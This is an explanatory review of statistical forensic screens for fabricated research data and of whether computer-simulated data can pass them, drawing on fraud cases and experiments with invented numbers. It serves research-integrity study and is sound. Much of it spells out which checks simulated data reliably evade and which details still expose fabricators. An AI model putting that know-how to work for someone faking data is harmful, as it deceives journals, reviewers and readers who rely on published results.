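# Can deliberately fabricated data pass statistical forensic screens?

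## What statistical screens for fabricated data check

Data fabrication means presenting data as measured when nobody measured them, for example by inventing the answers of forty survey respondents. *Can statistical methods reliably detect fraudulent data?* (Crone, 2025) distinguishes it from falsification, which means altering real data. In surveys, about 2% of scientists admit to having fabricated or falsified data at least once. Hartgerink (2020), in *Contributions towards understanding and building sustainable science*, considers that figure an underestimate because it relies on people reporting their own misconduct. The United States and the Netherlands together have several hundred thousand researchers, but only around a dozen cases there become public each year.

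Statistical screens check either summary statistics or individual-level data. Summary statistics are the figures a paper reports about its data, such as means, standard deviations (how widely values spread around the mean), test statistics, and p-values (the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect). Individual-level data, or raw data, contain one record per participant, patient or sample. They allow many more checks, but outsiders often cannot get them. When the psychologist Uri Simonsohn asked authors for their raw data, the most common answer was that the data no longer existed (*Just post it*, 2012).

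A screen is a statistical check that flags data for closer inspection but does not establish fraud. Errors, unusual but legitimate procedures, and fabrication can all produce the same pattern in the data. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values*, a commentary on trials in spine surgery, argues that only an investigation can determine which of them is responsible.

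Simonsohn observed that to fabricate data undetectably, a person must know what data on the subject normally look like and how much they should vary by chance. Reference comparisons check whether the data look normal for the subject, and sampling tests check whether their variation is consistent with chance. Consistency tests are more basic and check whether any dataset could have produced the reported figures.

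| Kind of screen | Test | Input |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency test | GRIM | A mean and its sample size |
| Consistency test | GRIMMER | A mean, a standard deviation and their sample size |
| Consistency test | statcheck | A test statistic, its degrees of freedom and its p-value |
| Sampling test | Carlisle's test | Means, standard deviations and sizes of trial groups before treatment |
| Sampling test | Variance analysis | Standard deviations and sizes of several groups |
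| Sampling test | Reversed Fisher method | A set of nonsignificant p-values |
| Sampling test | Terminal digits, Benford's law | Individual-level data |
| Reference comparison | Effect sizes | A reported effect and the effects in genuine studies of the same thing |
| Reference comparison | Correlations between variables | Usually individual-level data, plus genuine data on the same variables |

### Consistency tests

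If N people each give a whole-number answer, the answers add up to a whole number, so their mean must be a multiple of 1/N. Nick Brown and James Heathers built the GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means) on this fact. Because papers print rounded means, the test works with an interval. For a mean M printed to D decimal places, the total of all the scores must lie in

[(M − 0.5 × 10⁻ᴰ) × N, (M + 0.5 × 10⁻ᴰ) × N)

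where the interval includes its lower end and excludes its upper one. If it contains no whole number, no set of whole-number scores has that mean. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) gives the example of ten people with a reported mean of 56.47 on a symptom checklist. Their scores would have to total at least 564.65 and less than 564.75, which is impossible.

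For N participants and a mean reported to D decimals, the interval is N × 10⁻ᴰ wide, so the test weakens as the sample grows. With 25 participants and two decimals, only 25 of the 100 possible endings are attainable, so a mean typed in at random has about a one in four chance of passing. With 100 participants, the interval is 1 wide and always contains a whole number, so every mean passes. For means reported to one decimal, the test stops working at ten participants.

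Applying GRIM also requires knowing how researchers scored and reported their data. A failure is not evidence of a problem if the measure is continuous. Ages often mislead checkers because some researchers record them in fractions of a year. For 16 people, a mean of 3.4 passes, but it fails if the researchers meant 3.40 and dropped the zero. The calculation also changes when each score combines several ratings. In a dispute over experiments on whether men can smell sexual arousal, a critic found impossible means by treating each participant's score as a single rating. The original researchers replied that each score combined two or three ratings, so the total should be divided by two or three times the number of participants, which made some of the means possible.

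Standard deviations are constrained in a similar way, which Anaya (2016) used in *The GRIMMER test*. For N whole-number scores with mean m and variance v (the square of the standard deviation, calculated with N as the divisor), the sum of the squared scores equals N(v + m²). That sum must be a whole number, and it must be odd if the sum of the unsquared scores is odd and even if that sum is even. Suppose a paper reports five scores with a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 0.2. The scores add up to 5 and, allowing for rounding, their squares can only add up to 6. Because 5 is odd and 6 is even, no such scores exist. GRIMMER checks in turn whether the mean passes GRIM, whether the variance is attainable for that sample size, and whether that mean and variance can occur together. It has most power with small samples, many printed decimals and small standard deviations, and Crone puts its usual range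 at 5 to 99 participants.

The third consistency test, a program called statcheck, extracts results from the text of an article, recalculates each p-value from the reported test statistic and degrees of freedom (a number that depends mainly on sample size), and compares it with the printed one. It allows for rounding. For example, a paper might report t(28) = 2.0 with p < .05, though the recalculated p-value is .055. The 2.0 could be rounded from anything between 1.95 and 2.05, which gives p-values from .0613 down to .0498. Because some of these are below .05, statcheck does not flag the result. The program reads only results in the standard format of the American Psychological Association, misses most tables, and can wrongly flag p-values that have been corrected for multiple testing.

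An inconsistent p-value is weak evidence of misconduct because such errors are common. In *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) ran statcheck on 30,717 articles and found at least one inconsistency in half of those with readable results. In one article in eight, the error changed whether a result counted as significant.

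These tests assume nothing about chance or the subject of the study, so a failure is hard to explain away once the scale, sample size and rounding are certain. For the same reason, figures calculated from a dataset will pass even if a computer simulated it.

### Sampling tests

If researchers draw several groups from one population, the group means will vary by chance, and statisticians can calculate how much variation to expect. Sampling tests compare the variation in the reported data with that expected amount.

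Statistical screens can detect invented data because people have poor intuitions about randomness. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a "belief in the law of small numbers", the expectation that even a small sample will resemble the population it comes from. Someone asked to imagine four coin tosses will rarely imagine four heads or four tails, although four real tosses all match 12.5% of the time. A person with this misconception who makes up experimental results will tend to make groups that should be similar far too similar.

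One example is an experiment that Dirk Smeesters, a social psychologist at Erasmus University Rotterdam, published with a junior colleague in 2011. In it, 169 people received instructions in a red, blue or white folder, wrote about one of four subjects (among them Kate Moss and Albert Einstein), and then answered 20 general-knowledge questions. The combinations of folder color and subject made twelve groups of 13 to 16 people. The theory predicted high scores in six groups and low scores in the other six. The six groups predicted to score high averaged between 11.43 and 12.07 correct answers, and the other six averaged between 9.07 and 9.78.

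Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 3, so chance typically moves the mean of a group of 14 by about 0.8 of an answer (the standard error). Simonsohn calculated that the means within each set of six differed by only about 31% of a standard error. He then simulated the experiment 100,000 times, assuming that all the high groups had the same true mean and that all the low groups did too. This assumption favoured Smeesters, because real differences between the groups would have spread the means further apart. Only 21 simulations produced means as similar as the published ones.

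In the raw data, individual scores within the groups were also too evenly spread, with too few people sharing the same score. Again, only 21 of 100,000 simulations matched this pattern, and none matched both anomalies.

Smeesters told the investigating committee that he had left out some participants to get better results. Simonsohn (2014), in *Fake Data*, replied that dropping extreme observations for that purpose would have made the low means look too different from one another. He had instead found them too similar, which suggested that the data had not come from sampling. *Another Victim of Suspicious Data* (Akst) reports that Smeesters resigned after the investigation found evidence of misconduct in two papers.

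Several tests formalise this reasoning. The best known, developed by the British anaesthetist John Carlisle, applies to randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance. Before treatment starts, any difference between the groups in age, weight or blood pressure must therefore be due to chance. *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample* (Klang and Olsson, 2026) describes the procedure. For each baseline variable, the analyst recalculates the p-value for the difference between groups in two or three ways, subtracts each from 1, and keeps the value closest to 0.5, which is the least suspicious. Stouffer's method, a standard technique, then combines the values for all the variables into one number per trial. Across properly randomised trials, this number should fall anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability. A value near 0 means that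 the groups are suspiciously alike, and a value near 1 means that they are suspiciously different.

Carlisle's test assumes that the baseline variables are independent of one another and that the reported figures are labelled correctly, but either assumption may be wrong. Klang and Olsson applied the test to 568 trials and found 149 (26.2%) in the outer tenth of the range, where chance would put about 57. Confusion between standard deviations and standard errors could account for 32 of the 149. Assuming a correlation of 0.8 between all the variables in a trial reduced the share of extreme results to 9.2%, below what chance predicts, though correlations that strong throughout a trial are unlikely.

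The reversed Fisher method starts from p-values. Where there is no real effect, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. A fabricator who wants to show "no difference" may produce too many close to 1. The statistic is

χ² = −2 Σ ln(1 − (pᵢ − t) / (1 − t))

where the sum runs over the k p-values that lie above a threshold t, usually .05. The analyst compares the total with a chi-square distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. A p-value near 1 makes the term inside the logarithm nearly zero and so adds a large amount to the total. Hartgerink illustrates this with two sets of ten imaginary trials, one simulated with proper random variation and the other with far too little. The first has p-values between .249 and .877 and a total of 18.4, which is unremarkable. In the second every p-value is at least .994, and the total is 118. Tests that looked for an effect in the wrong direction can also produce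 a surplus of high p-values, so an analyst has to rule those out first.

Variance analysis applies the same idea to standard deviations, which also vary from sample to sample. The analyst first divides each group's variance by the pooled variance of all the groups:

zⱼ² = sⱼ² / V, where V = Σ(nⱼ − 1)sⱼ² / Σ(nⱼ − 1)

Here sⱼ is the standard deviation of group j and nⱼ its size. If the data are normally distributed and all groups share one true variance, (nⱼ − 1)sⱼ² divided by that variance follows a chi-square distribution with nⱼ − 1 degrees of freedom. A computer can therefore simulate many sets of variances, standardise them in the same way, and measure each set's spread by its standard deviation or range. The p-value is the share of simulated sets that are at least as uniform as the reported one. In Hartgerink's example it was .214 for the properly random trials and .02 for the others.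 The test requires the groups to have the same true variance, so pooling unlike quantities makes the p-value meaningless.

With individual-level data, screeners can test the digits themselves. The last digit of a precise measurement is mostly noise, so each digit from 0 to 9 should appear about a tenth of the time. A chi-square test on at least 50 values can show whether they do. Equal frequencies are expected only if the measurements have enough digits. In numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, the first and second digits are clearly uneven, and the frequencies are close to equal only from the third digit onwards.

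First digits follow a different rule. According to Benford's law, the probability that a number begins with the digit d is

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

which gives 30.1% for 1 and 4.6% for 9. The law holds for values spread smoothly over many powers of ten, because on a logarithmic scale the stretch from 1 to 2 takes up 30.1% of the distance from 1 to 10. Much scientific data does not qualify. Adult heights in centimetres nearly all begin with 1, and nobody should suspect them for it. Hartgerink asks for a range of at least 1 to 1,000,000, a true zero point, no cut-off values and no habit of rounding, and notes that the social sciences rarely meet these conditions. Crone gives a slightly looser range, up to 100,000, and adds that the test needs about 250 observations to have adequate power.

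### Reference comparisons

Fabricated data can be arithmetically possible and suitably noisy but still look nothing like real data on the same subject. The simplest check is to compare a study's effect size, the strength of its result on a standard scale such as a correlation, r, with those of earlier studies. Hartgerink gives the example of the "foot-in-the-door" technique, in which a small request prepares people to agree to a larger one. If a reasonable number of studies had found effects no larger than r = .2, a new study reporting r = .8 would deserve a closer look. Some papers by Diederik Stapel, a Dutch psychologist who confessed to fabricating data, reported effects that explained up to 95% of the variance in the outcome. The method catches only exaggerated effects, so it can't detect a fabricated finding of no effect.

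The other comparison uses relationships between variables. In reaction-time experiments, for example, people with slower average responses also tend to have more variable ones, and a fabricator may not know this or may be unable to reproduce it. The analyst checks where the suspect study's correlation falls among those from genuine studies. Another of Smeesters's papers failed this check badly. Participants had stated the most they would pay for each of two nearly identical T-shirts, and the two prices had a correlation of −.67, meaning that people who would pay more for one shirt tended to pay less for the other. When Simonsohn asked new participants about the same shirts, the correlation was .80.

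Reference comparisons require genuine data from studies similar enough for a fair comparison. Such data may not exist for a new topic, and an unusual population or method can make genuine results an outlier.

### Measuring how well a screen works

Researchers test a screen on datasets they know to be genuine or fabricated. Sensitivity is the share of fabricated datasets that the screen flags, and the false positive rate is the share of genuine datasets that it flags. Both depend on where researchers set the threshold for flagging. A stricter threshold flags fewer genuine datasets but misses more fabricated ones.

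The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises a test's performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that the test ranks a randomly chosen fabricated dataset as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect test scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Hartgerink treats values below 0.7 as poor, 0.7 to 0.8 as fair, 0.8 to 0.9 as good and above 0.9 as excellent.

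A test with an AUROC well below 0.5 does worse than chance, because it tends to rank genuine data as more suspicious than fabricated data. One version of variance analysis that Hartgerink tried pooled the variances of quantities as different as miles and daily births. Its AUROC was 0.264, meaning that it ranked the genuine dataset as more suspicious in about 74% of pairs. Reversing its rankings would have given a respectable 0.736 in that sample, but an analyst with a single suspect paper cannot know that the test needs reversing.

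## Why numbers computed from simulated data satisfy tests of reported statistics

Many screens work because people who make up numbers by hand misjudge chance. A computer can draw records at random from a specified process, and ordinary software can calculate means, standard deviations and p-values from them as it would from real measurements. Researchers simulate data for many honest reasons, such as planning a study, and simulated data become fabricated only when someone presents them as measurements. According to an old argument, no test of the reported statistics can then detect the fabrication.

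The argument goes back to a satirical 1941 essay by the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, reprinted in The Longest Now's *J. B. S. Haldane on Statistical Fraud* (2012). In it, a corrupt mathematician describes orders of faking to a dishonest student. First-order faking gives a single experiment a believable deviation from the theory. Second-order faking makes the total deviation across many experiments believable, and third-order faking also gives the separate deviations a believable distribution. Haldane thought people find it very hard to imitate the disorder of nature. His example was Moewus, a Berlin researcher whose algae counts fitted the theory extremely closely. Haldane reckoned that if every human being repeated the work monthly for a trillion years, they might expect one fit as good.

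The mathematician T. W. Körner later reprinted the essay in a textbook on Fourier analysis. He argued that the higher orders of faking had been difficult because they took so much calculation, and that computers had removed that obstacle. He concluded that "the statistical war against fraud is now over and the cheaters have won". Körner had in mind Haldane's tests of randomness, which are sampling tests and work differently from consistency tests and reference comparisons.

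### Consistency tests

Reported figures calculated correctly from a dataset of the stated kind must pass a consistency test, because the calculation does not depend on where the records came from.

Suppose a paper reports how 20 people answered a question on a scale from 1 to 7. The answers are two 3s, five 4s, seven 5s, four 6s and two 7s. They add up to 99, so the mean is 99/20 = 4.95. Their squares add up to 515, which gives a standard deviation of

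√[(515 − 99²/20) / 19] = 1.146

or 1.15 when rounded. For a mean of 4.95, GRIM requires a whole-number total of at least 98.9 and less than 99.1, and 99 qualifies. GRIMMER passes too, because 515 and 99 are both odd. Nobody gave these 20 answers, but the two printed figures contain no sign of that.

Someone who types in the results without creating any individual records is much more likely to fail. If 20 people give whole-number answers, their mean must be a multiple of .05, so only 20 of the 100 two-decimal endings are possible. A mean of 4.93 fails because it would need a total between 98.5 and 98.7. A mean typed at random passes with probability 0.2, and six such means all pass with probability 0.2⁶ = 0.000064, or about 1 in 15,600. A person who likes round endings such as .50 would do better than this. Standard deviations are restricted too. If the total is 99, the only possible values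 from 1.10 to 1.19 are 1.10, 1.15 and 1.19. A typed 1.17 fails because the squared answers would have to add up to 516, which is even, and whole numbers with an odd total always have squares that add up to an odd number.

Figures calculated from data are guaranteed to pass only if the checker makes the right assumptions. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* points out that some software rounds exact halves to the nearest even digit. If 40 people's whole-number scores add up to 225, their mean is 5.625, which such software prints as 5.62. The standard version of GRIM would then require a total of at least 224.6 and less than 225. No whole number falls in that range, so the test would reject a correct mean, whether the data were genuine or simulated.

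These tests were designed to check whether reported statistics are consistent, so it is not a defect that numbers computed from simulated data pass them. *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) presents its method as a way of verifying summary statistics. Heathers's later book, *An Introduction to Forensic Metascience* (2025), describes the whole field as a way of evaluating consistency and adds that it is "not designed to 'find fraud'". *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) similarly notes that GRIM and statcheck were not designed with papers in mind whose tables were written entirely by a language model. But if a model writes a table directly, with no underlying records, the table is not guaranteed to pass, because its means were not calculated from data.

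### Sampling tests

A sampling test starts from a null hypothesis, for instance that chance alone assigned patients to the groups of a trial. If the null hypothesis is true and the test is well calibrated, its p-value satisfies

P(p ≤ α) = α

for every threshold α between 0 and 1. A test with a threshold of .01 then flags 1% of datasets, which is its nominal error rate. When a computer draws all the groups at random from one population, it makes the null hypothesis true. The test will flag 1% of the simulated trials, just as it flags 1% of properly randomised real ones.

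Tausk (2022) points out in *On the incorrect use of Carlisle's method for dichotomous variables* that Carlisle's method, the best-known sampling test, implicitly assumes the fabricator worked by hand, without a random number generator. In Tausk's view, the method has little power to detect actual fraud and often picks up simple mistakes and typos instead.

Simonsohn's comparison of Smeesters's published means with 100,000 simulated sets shows why simulation works so well against this kind of screen. If a fabricator had produced the published means with that same simulation, they would be one more random draw, equally likely to take any place in the ranking by uniformity. They would have about a 21 in 100,000 chance of being as uniform as Smeesters's means.

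Running several sampling tests distinguishes simulated data from genuine data no better than running one. If an analyst runs ten independent tests at the 5% level, about 40% of simulated datasets will fail at least one test (1 − 0.95¹⁰), but so will about 40% of genuine ones.

Simulating data by computer helps a fabricator avoid detection only if the results vary as much as real data would. The overly uniform trials that Hartgerink used to illustrate the reversed Fisher method were also computer-generated, but the program kept the mean and standard deviation almost constant from trial to trial and added too little noise.

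Some tests also have a true error rate far from the nominal one, and simulated data are flagged at the true rate. Tausk examined the use of Carlisle's method with Fisher's exact test on yes-or-no characteristics, such as whether a patient smokes. With 100 patients per group and a characteristic that 5% of them have, the test wrongly flags about 38% of properly randomised comparisons as too similar, however strict the threshold. This happens because so few splits are possible that the most even ones occur often, and these give a p-value of exactly 1. When Tausk simulated 100,000 trials with 20 such characteristics, each shared by half the patients, and combined the results by Stouffer's method, the combined p-values averaged about .99 instead of .5. The simulated trials were properly randomised, so the flags reflected a fault in the test.

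Genuine data can do worse than simulated data. Correlated baseline variables and mislabelled standard errors can push real trials into the outer tenth of the range of Carlisle's test. Klang and Olsson found about a quarter of their trials there, whereas only 10% of simulated trials with independent variables and correct labels would fall there.

### Reference comparisons

A reference comparison tests the null hypothesis that the data resemble those of real studies on the same subject. Simulation does not guarantee this resemblance, because a person or a model has to choose the average effect, spread and correlations that the computer adds random variation to, and may choose wrongly. In one of Hartgerink's experiments, even psychologists who said they had used random number generators tended to invent effects larger than the genuine ones.

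Correlations are especially easy to get wrong because a study with many variables has many correlations. Data Colada, a blog that Simonsohn writes with Leif Nelson and Joseph Simmons, described a retracted paper whose dataset contained ratings of several emotions. Shame and embarrassment are closely related, but their correlation was −.27, and the correlation between fear and anxiety was −.01. Drawing each emotion separately at random would produce correlations near zero, however good the random numbers were.

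How hard it is to choose realistic values for a simulation depends on the subject. In *Realistic quantum device data synthesized by consumer AI*, Frolov and Kravchenko (2026) used ChatGPT to produce data resembling well-known experiments on quantum electronics. ChatGPT did not need many measurements to imitate, because fairly simple equations describe many of the clearest signals in the field. They doubt that the statistical checks developed in psychology and medicine will be enough to detect such fabrication. They also note that ChatGPT may leave out parts of the physics of real devices, such as jumps to higher energy levels, and an expert could look for these omissions. In psychology, by contrast, no equation predicts how strongly shame and embarrassment should correlate, so a psychologist simulating the data has to take the figure from earlier studies, which a screener can also consult.

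### The limit on any test

A general theorem covers all these cases. Let P be the distribution of genuine datasets on some subject, meaning the probability of each dataset that real studies could produce, and let Q be the distribution of fabricated ones. Any test amounts to a list A of datasets that it will flag. Its false positive rate is P(A), the probability that a genuine dataset is on the list, and its sensitivity is Q(A). Then

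sensitivity − false positive rate = Q(A) − P(A) ≤ TV(P, Q)

where TV(P, Q), the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one list. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no datasets in common. The proof is immediate: no single list can show a bigger difference than the biggest one. *Lower bounds for hypothesis testing based on information theory* states the same fact in terms of errors. The false positive rate and the share of fabricated datasets that a test misses can never add up to less than 1 − TV(P, Q).

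In a hypothetical example, genuine studies of an effect report sizes that are normally distributed with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10. If a fabricator produces studies with the same spread around 0.50, the total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.68. The best test on effect size flags everything above 0.40, which catches 84% of the fabricated studies and 16% of the genuine ones. If a better-informed fabricator centres the studies on 0.35, the distance falls to 0.20, and the best test catches 60% of the fabricated studies but also flags 40% of the genuine ones.

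The distance also limits the AUROC, which cannot exceed ½ + TV − TV²/2 for any analysis of the same numbers. For a distance of 0.20, the limit is 0.68, which is poor by Hartgerink's standards.

No test does better than guessing if the distance between the distributions of genuine and fabricated data is zero. At any greater distance some test does, but finding the best one requires knowing both distributions. Screeners have only samples of genuine studies and rarely know how a fabricator worked. Fabricators don't know the genuine distribution exactly either, so they cannot be sure they have matched it.

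A second result, the data-processing inequality, concerns what happens when a paper reports only summary statistics. Write T for the calculation that turns records into a summary. Then

TV(T(P), T(Q)) ≤ TV(P, Q)

Genuine and fabricated data are never easier to tell apart from a summary than from the underlying records, because anyone who has the records can calculate the summary and apply any test of it. Someone who has only the summary cannot run every test of the records, because a summary discards information.

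A different set of 20 answers can have the same mean and standard deviation as the set in the GRIM example. Four 3s, no 4s, ten 5s, five 6s and one 7 also add up to 99, and their squares also add up to 515, so the mean is again 4.95 and the standard deviation 1.15. Someone who saw these answers might wonder why nobody chose 4, the middle of the scale, when four people chose 3 and ten chose 5, but could not tell the two sets apart from the mean and standard deviation alone.

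Under the inequality, a summary can be as informative as the records, and for some purposes it is, but in practice the records often reveal much more. Simonsohn obtained the prices that people had supposedly offered for T-shirts in one of Smeesters's studies and found that only about 20% were multiples of $5, as would be expected if the prices were chosen at random. In all the comparison studies, people used round prices far more often. Means and standard deviations would not have shown this difference.

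### Where the argument fails

Statistics computed from simulated data are guaranteed to pass consistency tests only if they are copied into the paper correctly. A fabricator who simulates 20 whole-number answers, obtains a mean of 4.95 and reports it as 4.59 will fail GRIM, because the answers would have to total between 91.7 and 91.9, and no whole number lies in that range. Honest researchers often make copying errors too, so such an error is evidence of fabrication only if fabricators make them more often.

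Editing the results later has the same effect. If a fabricator dislikes the simulated mean and changes it from 4.95 to 5.12 in the table, the new mean fails. An arbitrary replacement has the same one-in-five chance of passing as any other typed mean, and the standard deviation, test statistic and p-value may no longer fit it. Altering the records and recalculating everything leaves no such mismatch, so the evidence has to come from the dataset. In 2023 Data Colada described evidence of fraud in four articles co-authored by the Harvard professor Francesca Gino. Journals retracted all four, and a Harvard investigation found direct evidence that someone had tampered with data. Gino has denied committing fraud.

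Other failures come from simulating the wrong process. Data Colada analysed an experiment in which customers reported the mileage of up to four cars. For each of the four cars, the distances driven were spread evenly between 0 and 50,000 miles. People tend to round large numbers when they write them by hand, but the later mileages showed no rounding. Data Colada suspected that someone had used a spreadsheet's random number function. An even spread over that range has a mean of 25,000 and a standard deviation of about 14,400. Both figures would pass a consistency test, and a reader could not tell from them that the distances stopped abruptly at 50,000.

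Statistics computed from simulated data can also fail consistency tests if the simulation doesn't produce the kind of records the paper describes. The paper with the emotion ratings described a scale of whole numbers from 0 to 10, but Data Colada found decimals and negative numbers in the dataset. Means calculated from such records need not be multiples of 1/N, so GRIM could reject them even if the author calculated and copied every one correctly.

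A small fault in the simulation may become obvious only across many studies. In the imaginary example, the better-informed fabricator centred effects on 0.35, half a standard deviation from the genuine average, and the distance between the fabricated and genuine distributions was 0.20. Across 16 independent studies, the standard deviation of the average effect is a quarter as large, so the same gap becomes two standard deviations. The distance rises to 0.68, the same as the careless fabricator's after one study.

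Simonsohn accumulated evidence in this way against a paper by the psychologist Lawrence Sanna and colleagues, which claimed that being physically higher up makes people kinder. In one experiment, participants went up to a theatre stage, went down to the orchestra pit or stayed where they were, and then poured hot sauce for someone else to eat. The three groups poured very different amounts, averaging 39.74, 85.74 and 65.73 grams, but their standard deviations all lay between 24.58 and 25.65. About 1.3% of simulations produced standard deviations that similar. For the other two experiments, the figures were 5.3% and 2.6%. None of these results is strong evidence of misconduct on its own, but only 15 of 100,000 simulations of the whole paper produced standard deviations as similar overall as the reported ones.

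Several studies can also agree too closely in ways that no single study reveals. Error Statistics' *Who ya gonna call for statistical Fraudbusting* (2014) describes the case of the psychologist Jens Förster, who reported many experiments with three groups each. His theory predicted low, medium and high scores in the three groups. He was accused of reporting means that followed a straight line too closely. Even if the true means lie exactly on a line, chance should push the middle group off it in most experiments, so a long series of nearly perfect lines is suspicious even though a single one is unremarkable. Förster denied manipulating data. Hartgerink calls such patterns second-order results, because they appear only when someone compares the results of several studies. In Stapel's case, the means were too similar across experiments in different papers.

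If a computer draws every study independently and the fabricator reports them all, sampling tests on the whole series will flag it only at their usual error rate. But if the fabricator reruns each simulation until the result looks right, each published study is plausible on its own, while together the studies match the prediction too closely. Honest researchers can produce the same pattern by repeating or discarding experiments. Gregor Mendel's pea counts matched his predicted ratios so closely that the statistician Ronald Fisher put the chance of such a match at 7 in 100,000. Simonsohn thinks selective reporting could explain this, since Mendel wanted his counts to match the theory. It could not explain Smeesters's results, because his hypothesis did not require the groups to resemble one another so closely.

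Realistic variation between studies is harder to simulate. Real studies of one effect differ in their participants, settings and equipment, so their results vary more than they would from sampling alone. If a fabricator uses the same true effect in every simulation, the results lack this extra variation. A sampling test will not detect its absence, because the test's null hypothesis is that the studies share one true effect. Only a comparison with a genuine series of studies could reveal that it is missing.

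Long series of measurements on one object are difficult to fabricate because some features must stay the same throughout. A real experiment on a quantum device may generate thousands of files, and the device's own pattern of peaks and dips should recur in them. Frolov and Kravchenko found that ChatGPT, in a version based on GPT-5.4, could produce a few convincing datasets for such a device but lost track of its own changes over many rounds of work. They therefore recommend that researchers share large volumes of primary data. Their finding concerns one tool in mid-2026 and may not hold for later ones.

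### Which version of the claim survives

Körner's verdict is right, but for a narrower case than he described. It holds when a computer draws the kind of records the paper describes from a process that meets a test's assumptions, and the paper reports the results without selection, error or alteration. The paper will then always pass correctly applied consistency tests, and well-calibrated sampling tests will flag it no more often than they flag genuine work. The fabricator needs to know nothing about the subject except the format of the data.

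To pass a reference comparison, a fabricator must know which effects, spreads and correlations are close to the real ones, and a random number generator cannot supply that knowledge. The fabricator must also keep these values believable across every study in the series. The total variation bound shows that success is possible in principle, because no test can separate two identical distributions. It does not show that any fabricator has come close to the genuine distribution, which only experiments with known fabrications can measure.

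## Experiments with invented digits, coefficients and patient records

To find out how well people fabricate data, researchers ask volunteers to invent some and then compare it with genuine data or with what chance would produce. The volunteers have ranged from statistics students to lung specialists. Most did well on the features they were thinking about, such as the size of a number or a believable average, but worse on features that few people think about, such as final digits, the strength of the relationship between two variables, and the careless habits of real survey respondents.

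### Random digits

In *Data fabrication*, Mosimann, Wiseman and Edelman (1995) asked people to invent numbers for a "pick 3" lottery, where each digit from 0 to 9 is equally likely in each of three places, and to make the digits as random as they could. Many participants failed to produce an even spread. Of the 8,280 digits they wrote, 1 was the most common, followed by 2, 3, 6, 4, 9, 7, 0, 8 and 5. The leftmost digits came closest to an even spread, but people who succeeded in one place were not especially likely to succeed in another. Participants' preferences also had little in common, so a screener can't just look for a digit that all fabricators overuse.

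These participants could focus entirely on making the digits random. Someone inventing blood pressures has to choose leading digits that give a believable value, and may not think about the last digit. Mosimann and colleagues concluded that final digits are worth checking even when a fabricator expects the check.

People can improve with training, however. In *Can People Behave "Randomly"?*, Neuringer (1986) had students type random sequences using two numbers on a keyboard. At first, every student's sequences differed significantly from chance. After receiving feedback on 5 or 10 statistics, the students learned to type sequences that were indistinguishable from a computer's random numbers on those statistics. But a sequence made from two numbers is much simpler than a dataset, and the students might still have failed a test on which they had received no feedback.

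### Regression coefficients

A regression coefficient estimates how much an outcome changes when one variable rises by one unit and the others stay the same. For *Not the First Digit! Using Benford's Law to Detect Fraudulent Scientific Data*, Diekmann (2004) asked students in statistics courses at the University of Bern to invent plausible coefficients that supported the hypothesis that higher unemployment benefits prolong unemployment. Each student filled in a table with a four-digit coefficient for benefits and nine more for other variables, such as education and job experience.

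Diekmann tested the digits against Benford's law, which also covers digits after the first. The frequency of second digits should fall from 12.0% for 0 to 8.5% for 9, and fourth digits should be almost evenly distributed. For comparison, he collected genuine coefficients from the *American Journal of Sociology*. The first digits of about a thousand coefficients from 1996 and 1997 fitted the law well, but those of a second sample of 1,457 deviated significantly (p = .007), mainly because 10.1% were 5s instead of the expected 7.9%.

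The invented first digits passed the test at the usual 5% threshold in both experiments, one with 100 coefficients from ten students (p = .223) and the other with 130 from thirteen (p = .054). The same test would have flagged one of the two genuine samples. Sample size explains part of this difference, because a test on 1,457 numbers can detect much smaller deviations than a test on 100. But the students also favoured low first digits, as the law predicts, although their questionnaire did not mention the law. Their second digits failed in both experiments (p = .001 and p = .005).

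Both experiments pooled the students' answers, so they could not show whether the test would catch an individual. In a third experiment, Diekmann asked each student for 100 coefficients and tested every student separately. Fourteen students produced 882 coefficients in about 35 minutes, and only four of them finished. The test flagged three of the fourteen on their first digits, ten on their second, twelve on their third and thirteen on their fourth. The one student who passed at every position had written only 26 coefficients, too few for a reliable test. All eight students who supplied at least 50 fourth digits failed the fourth-digit test.

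These detection rates are high, but Diekmann reported no matching false positive rate. He tested genuine coefficients only in large pools from many articles, and only on their first and second digits. An honest author's table might fail more often than the pool, for example because several of its coefficients have similar sizes. The test also does not carry over to other statistics, because the first digits of means, standard deviations and correlations in the same journal fitted Benford's law much less well. Diekmann and Jann (2010), in *Benford's Law and Fraud Detection*, later called it very doubtful that the law can separate manipulated estimates from genuine ones.

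### Relationships between variables

*How does correlation structure differ between real and fabricated data-sets?* (2003) is a study of whether people can invent two variables that are correlated about as strongly as in real data. Akhtar-Danesh and Dehghan-Kooshkghazi recruited staff from two Iranian medical schools, excluding statisticians and epidemiologists, and asked them to make up data by hand as if they were committing fraud. Thirty-four people returned their forms.

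One task was to invent the heights and weights of 40 female students. Participants saw a summary of 65 real students, who had an average height of 159.5 cm, an average weight of 54.5 kg and a correlation of .43 between the two. Still, 18 of the 34 participants produced a correlation above .70, and ten of those reached .90 or more. If the true correlation is .43, 95% of samples of 40 people will have correlations between about .14 and .65. A reference comparison would therefore have flagged at least those 18 datasets.

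The article also shows how easily honest researchers make the kind of error that consistency tests are designed to detect. It reports an average of .33 for the 34 correlations, but its other figures make that impossible. The lowest average consistent with the article's counts and its minimum correlation of −.097 is about .40.

In the other task, participants invented the birth weights of 40 boys born between weeks 38 and 44 of pregnancy. Among 637 real boys born in those weeks, weight had almost no correlation with the length of the pregnancy (r = .03). Twenty-two of the 34 invented datasets had a correlation significantly different from zero, and in 20 of them it was positive. Used as a screen, this test would have detected 65% of the invented datasets and wrongly flagged 4.4% of 2,500 random samples of 40 drawn from the real babies. The participants may have relied on the general knowledge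 that babies grow heavier during pregnancy, which was of little use for babies born this late.

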